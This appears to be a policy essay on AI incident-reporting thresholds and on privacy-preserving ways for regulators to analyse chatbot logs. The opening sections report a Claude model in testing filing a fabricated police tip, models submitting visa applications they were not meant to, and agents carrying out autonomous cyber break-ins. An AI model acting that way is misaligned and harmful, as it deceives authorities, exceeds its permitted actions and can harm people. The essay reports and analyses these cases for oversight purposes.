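On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its Claude Haiku 4.5 model by having it perform example tasks on random web pages. The model found a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area". Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that they did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. The website treated the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

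Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The next day it told US officials that its models had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic published its report on 9 October. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, but MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026.

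None of this met a legal trigger for reporting. Nobody was hurt, the models damaged nothing, and a false tip to the police does not deceive the model's developer. Anthropic thought Claude was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the company described the effects of the cases in its report as minimal. That seems fair for the visa forms, but a false lead in a murder case could have done more harm if the spam filter had let it through.

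#### Why a shorter deadline would have helped little

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic found the tip. If SB 53 had covered the incident, Anthropic would have had until 13 October to report it, and would have met the deadline with several days to spare. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about 1 October, which would have saved the police less than a week.

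Anthropic found these cases because it started reviewing old test transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins. The first search missed a batch of transcripts, and a wider one later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

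Companies often depend on people to notice what their software misses. In a study of AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of service faults. Hugging Face's staff and their AI tools found the July attack before OpenAI knew its models were involved. This supports Dixon and Frase's proposal to let employees and the public report incidents too.

### What lower thresholds would catch, and what they would cost

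Laws that require reports only after harm has occurred produce many reports of events that a government would hear about anyway. Officials in British Columbia knew about the shooting without a report, but they needed to know that a company had banned a user for violent content eight months earlier, before anyone had been harmed.

LawAI recommends that California require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls, carries out a cyberattack autonomously or disrupts critical infrastructure, whether or not harm results. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they believed was important to public safety. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three of the four reporting triggers in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act also require no harm, and companies would have 72 hours to report.

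These proposals would catch the Hugging Face intrusion, and LawAI's might catch the false tip as a near miss. They are less suited to catching misuse. The extortion campaign had human organisers, so it was arguably not an autonomous cyberattack. California would receive a report of the June 2025 ban only if OpenAI considered the case important enough to public safety, and OpenAI had already decided that it did not justify calling the police.

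A rule for misuse could instead depend on the judgment of the company's own staff. For example, the rule could require a provider to send the regulator a short report, without the user's name, whenever a trained reviewer recommended telling the police. This would be easier to apply than a test of catastrophic risk, but it could discourage companies from letting reviewers write such recommendations down. The regulator would therefore also have to check a sample of banned accounts.

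The burden of reporting differs greatly between the two kinds of incident. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. A regulator could easily read three reports, and because the transcripts came from tests, they contained no customer's private conversations. Searching the transcripts takes most of the effort. A company that didn't search would have nothing to report, so LawAI also wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

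For misuse, a lower reporting threshold exposes users to the false alarms Geist warned about. BetaKit also reports OpenAI's concern that excessive enforcement can distress young people and their families. Both concerns are much stronger for reports to the police than for anonymous reports to a regulator, so it would make sense to set a lower threshold for the regulator.

### How far hindsight distorts the test

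It is easy to see what OpenAI should have done now that we know who the user was. But suppose a provider's staff have the same debate about 1,000 accounts a year, and one of those users goes on to kill someone. Reporting all 1,000 to the police would identify the killer, but would also put 999 other people under suspicion. If the figure were 20, reporting them all would be much easier to defend. OpenAI has not published how many accounts prompt this debate among its staff.

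Geist thought OpenAI's process sounded quite reasonable from what he had heard, although in hindsight it would have been good to report the attacker. Brian McQuinn, who studies AI and conflict at the University of Regina, told Global News that he wants data on the people companies remove for threatening to harm themselves or others, and on whether anyone followed up. A government could use that data to judge a reporting threshold by its results across many cases.

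The server failure at OpenAI on 4 July, which now looks like a warning, raises the same difficulty. A rule covering near misses with a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 7 July, the day before the agents resumed their attacks. With a 15-day deadline, the report would not have been due until three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. But OpenAI's engineers thought they had fixed the problem, and an official who read their report on 7 July would probably have thought so too.

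These cases are also unusual because they became public. They can show that a definition is too narrow, but not what share of all incidents a better definition would cover, because nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed.

The table gives the likely result for each case. From 2027, New York's results should match California's, with a deadline of 72 hours.

| Case | Report due under EU Article 55? | Report due under California's SB 53? | How authorities learned of it |
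|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge: ban, June 2025 | No; not yet in force, and no harm | No; not yet in force, and no harm | They did not learn of it before the shooting |
| Tumbler Ridge: shooting, February 2026 | Unclear; to the AI Office by about 22 February if the Act applied | No; too few victims and the wrong kind of event | OpenAI contacted the RCMP afterwards |
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Arguable; to the AI Office within 5 days | No; not yet in force, and far too little damage | Anthropic told them voluntarily |
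| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Probably; to the AI Office by about 25 July | Doubtful; to the Office of Emergency Services by about 4 August | Public statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI; OpenAI also told the AI Office |
| Visa applications and false tip, disclosed October 2026 | No; none of the listed harms | No; no injury, and no deception of the developer | Anthropic told the police on 7 October and US officials on 8 October |

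## Whether logs can be analysed without exposing users

Geist and his critics could probably agree on giving a regulator statistics instead of conversations. The logs would stay with the provider, software would analyse them, and officials would receive only the results.

AI companies already study their own users in roughly this way. Their methods are good at describing common uses but much worse at finding rare and dangerous ones.

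### How Anthropic groups conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study what people do with Claude, and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations.
2. A small AI model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details.
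3. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts similar summaries into clusters.
4. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few accounts or conversations.
5. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
6. Another check by a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
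7. Clio arranges the clusters into broader topics for analysts to browse.

One user in the public WildChat collection asked how to make a father character in a modified version of the game Minecraft. Clio put the conversation in a cluster about video game development. An analyst would see the cluster's title, description and size, but not the user's request. Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49.

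Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category. On a second set about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%, which is the more relevant figure for a regulator of misuse. The researchers think accuracy fell partly because Claude, which wrote the test conversations, tended to avoid writing realistic ones about crime.

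In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. An AI model did the scoring. It had correctly scored about 98% of a separate test set, but it could miss the same private information as the models it was checking.

Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of the system. They recovered the diagnoses of invented patients in up to 65% of cases when the copy processed a small number of chats, and in 2% of cases when it processed 100,000 chats using Claude models.

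### How OpenAI labels messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's best-known study, sorted messages into categories that the researchers chose in advance. It took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A program called Privacy Filter removed identifying details. An AI model then read each message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and the researchers saw only the labels it assigned, such as "translation" or "computer programming".

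To test the labels, staff classified 149 messages from WildChat by hand. The researchers compared the results using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The model scored 0.83 against the staff's majority view on whether a message was related to work, and 0.56 on its topic. The staff agreed with each other less, scoring 0.66 and 0.47. The model scored only 0.14 on whether the user seemed satisfied. Software can therefore label some things about as well as people can, but a regulator should ask for a separate test of each label, because "attempted fraud" may be much harder to recognise than "translation".

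The study left out banned accounts and deleted conversations, so a regulator using the same method would miss many of the people it wanted to count.

Fixed categories are still better than clusters for measuring how common something is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which gives guidance to outside researchers, warns against using clusters to estimate how often a harm occurs, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and the naming instructions favour titles that clearly describe harm. A question about what went wrong in each conversation also needs a "nothing notable" option, because otherwise Claude will find something wrong in all of them.

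### Tools a regulator could use

A regulator could combine several methods, each with its own weaknesses.

| Method | What can still leak | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Totals in answer to set questions | Figures that someone can work out by subtraction | Labelling errors; misuse that fits no category |
| Minimum group size | Anything that everyone in a published group has in common | Smaller groups disappear |
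| Differential privacy (random noise) | A little with each answer, which adds up | Small counts become unreliable |
| Secure room | Whatever the approved results reveal | Analysts can't check odd results against the text |
| Sample read by vetted staff | The conversations in the sample | Rare misuse seldom appears |

Totals can reveal information about individual users. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the system hides the third category because it is too small, anyone can work out that one user was highly frustrated. Comparing two totals can also expose someone. Suppose 412 people in a town asked about bankruptcy, and 411 of them were 90 or younger. If the town has only one resident over 90, that person must have asked about bankruptcy.

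A minimum group size prevents the simplest cases of exposure. When Chatterji and colleagues compared ChatGPT use with people's jobs, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the data had included 99 anaesthesiologists, the system would have hidden them or counted them under a broader heading such as medical professionals.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a study from Google, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E:

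Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value protects people better. The number δ (delta) allows for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times.

The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add a random number to it. Suppose a provider closed 12,000 accounts for fraud last month and 4 for serious work on a biological weapon. With ε at 0.1, the random number falls between −30 and +30 about 95% of the time. The provider might report 11,983 fraud accounts, which is wrong by 0.14% and just as useful. But it might report 19 weapons accounts, or −11, and the regulator would learn almost nothing. With ε at 1, the weapons figure would be between 1 and 7 about 97% of the time,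 but the account holders would have weaker protection.

Each new answer also weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, ten answers about the same accounts at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 1. Without a limit, an official could ask the same question a thousand times and average out the noise. The regulator would therefore need to cap the total ε and choose which questions to ask within that cap.

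Liu and colleagues applied this approach to a simplified version of Clio. Their system, Urania, adds noise when it forms the clusters and when it measures their size. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and writes each cluster's description using only the most common keywords, not the text of the conversations.

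Adding noise to protect privacy made Urania miss many topics. Without noise, it found 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio had found in the same public conversations. It found 72% at the weakest privacy setting and only 8% at the strictest, which still had a total ε of about 5, far looser than the values in the example above. An AI model comparing individual descriptions chose Urania's over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of cases, so the remaining topics were still readable. But the researchers could not tell which kinds of conversation were missing, which is what a regulator of misuse most needs to know.

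Urania also protects each conversation separately, not everything a user has written. For someone with 100 conversations, the guarantee is up to 100 times weaker, measured by ε. The heaviest users therefore have the least protection, whether they are committing fraud or talking to a chatbot every night because they are lonely. Counting each account only once would fix this, but the count would then not show how heavily anyone used the service.

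Urania resisted Annamalai and colleagues' attack much better than Clio did. It seems well suited to monthly totals for common misuse, where the counts are large enough that the noise hardly matters.

### Secure rooms and sample audits

In a secure room, analysts run queries on the data and take away only approved results. Chatterji and colleagues used a digital version of this arrangement to link about 130,000 ChatGPT users to information about their jobs. Each analysis needed approval from a committee of six of the paper's authors, then from the outside company that supplied the job data. Neither side could see the other's records, and the supplier deleted its data when the study ended.

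A regulator could set up something similar with a provider. The main risk is that approved results together reveal more than any one of them, so somebody has to keep track of which results have been released. Analysts also can't investigate a strange result by reading the conversations behind it.

Someone therefore has to read a few conversations. Anthropic designed Clio so that people wouldn't have to read them, but staff still read 200 to test it. Vetted officials could read a random sample on the provider's computers, with names removed. This would still expose some people, since a user who describes a rare illness and a small village may be recognisable without a name.

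Random samples are poor at finding misuse that the classifier missed. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contained such misuse, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including even one. Officials could find more by sampling from conversations that the classifier scored as slightly suspicious but didn't flag. If the top-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations contained half of the missed cases, a sample of 1,000 from that group would include about five. But officials would also read about 995 conversations that contained no misuse, chosen only because of their scores.

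Limits on what reviewers can see would reduce the harm. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes a tool with some of these limits, which Anthropic already sells to employers. It analyses a sample of employees' sessions with Claude and hides their names by default. The employer can allow someone to reveal names, and the tool records each time that person does so. Sessions about health, politics, religion or trade unions count only towards overall statistics. A regulator's audit could use the same approach, with a judge or an independent official deciding when to reveal a name.

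A regulator could also test detection without reading anyone's conversations. It could write its own examples of fraud, run them through test accounts and count how many the provider flagged. The results would depend on how realistic the examples were, and real fraudsters may use methods that officials haven't thought of.

### How a minimum size hides the worst users

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether anyone is using a chatbot to make a virus more dangerous. The provider analyses a month of conversations with a minimum group size of 100 accounts. Sixty accounts asked for help doing this, and 20,000 others asked ordinary questions about microbiology.

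If the system keeps the 60 accounts in their own cluster, it deletes the cluster for being too small. If it merges them with the others, they make up 0.3% of a cluster with a title like "Explain microbiology concepts". Either way, the regulator cannot see the group it was looking for. Lowering the minimum cluster size to 50 would reveal the group, but also groups of 60 people with a rare disease.

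Under this rule, a person who sends 50,000 messages from a single account counts as one account and drops out of the results. A company that spreads its traffic over 5,380 fake accounts, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, easily passes the minimum. Clio is therefore better at finding large networks than individual heavy users. Tamkin and colleagues accept that it is "not useful" for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

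When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. It found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation broke the rules. This is strong evidence that protecting users' privacy conflicts with detecting misuse, because Anthropic designed the protections and still found it had to remove some of them.

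The conflict is less serious if the provider searches for the misusers and the regulator only checks how well it does so. For small groups, the provider could report "between 1 and 99 accounts" instead of leaving a blank. That would reveal very little about anyone, but the regulator would know that the problem exists and that it should ask more about it.

### One million users and ten threats

False alarms, which already complicate OpenAI's mental health figures, become a much bigger problem when a classifier looks for people planning violence, who are far rarer. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 1 million users are planning serious violence. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

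- true alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

If the provider reported every flagged user to the police, officers would investigate about 112 people for each one who was a real threat. With a billion users and the same rates, there would be about a million false alarms.

Human review can greatly reduce the number of harmless people referred to the police. Suppose, for illustration, that trained reviewers clear 98% of the false alarms and recognise eight of the nine real threats flagged. The provider would then refer 28 people, eight of them dangerous, which is a reasonable number to investigate. But the reviewers would have read private conversations from about 1,000 harmless people, and two of the ten threats would have gone unreported. Tamkin and colleagues say that authorised staff check suspicious clusters before Anthropic acts on them, but don't report how often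 the staff decide that nothing is wrong.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every threat. Wrongly flagging 0.01% of harmless users instead of 0.1% would cut false alarms from about 1,000 to about 100, while a perfect catch rate would add only one true alarm. Clio can help because false alarms often have something in common. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications, computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A provider can fix mistakes like these for thousands of users at once.

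### The first studies by outsiders

In 2026 Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR use its logs to study their own research questions. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing the conversations themselves, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

The researchers wrote the questions and tested them on WildChat. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran them on Claude's logs and checked every cluster by hand before sharing the results. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work with serious consequences, such as legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

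The pilot was slow and expensive. It began in February, and two of the three teams were still writing up their results when Anthropic published its account in August. Some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading answers on Claude's logs, and the mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

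Some of the clusters described misuse, although none of the three studies was mainly about it. Anthropic shared most of these clusters but altered or removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. These changes and removals affected less than 5% of the clusters and conversations in each study.

Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers an attack like theirs possible but impractical. It plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the small groups that a regulator might look for.

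The pilot shows that outsiders can study private logs without seeing them, but it didn't test what would happen if a government asked the questions. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, left out business customers and had the final say over which results to share. A regulator investigating Anthropic could not accept the company having that final say, so an independent body would have to check the results for privacy instead.

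### A model from health research

Health researchers in England already work in a similar way on a much larger scale. Since 2020, the OpenSAFELY system has let approved researchers study the records of tens of millions of patients without downloading them. Researchers write their analysis using made-up data, and the system runs it on the real records, which stay with the companies that supply family doctors' software. Trained staff check the results for small numbers before releasing them. The system also publishes a log of the analyses, so patients can see how researchers have used their records.

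A regulator could ask AI providers to support the same arrangement, but chatbot logs would be harder to analyse than medical records. Doctors record many diagnoses with standard codes, while a model would have to infer from the text whether someone is a scammer or a novelist. Fraudsters also disguise what they are doing, which patients have little reason to do with their doctor. The provider also has a stake in the results, so the regulator would need a way to confirm that the provider had run the analysis on all of its logs.
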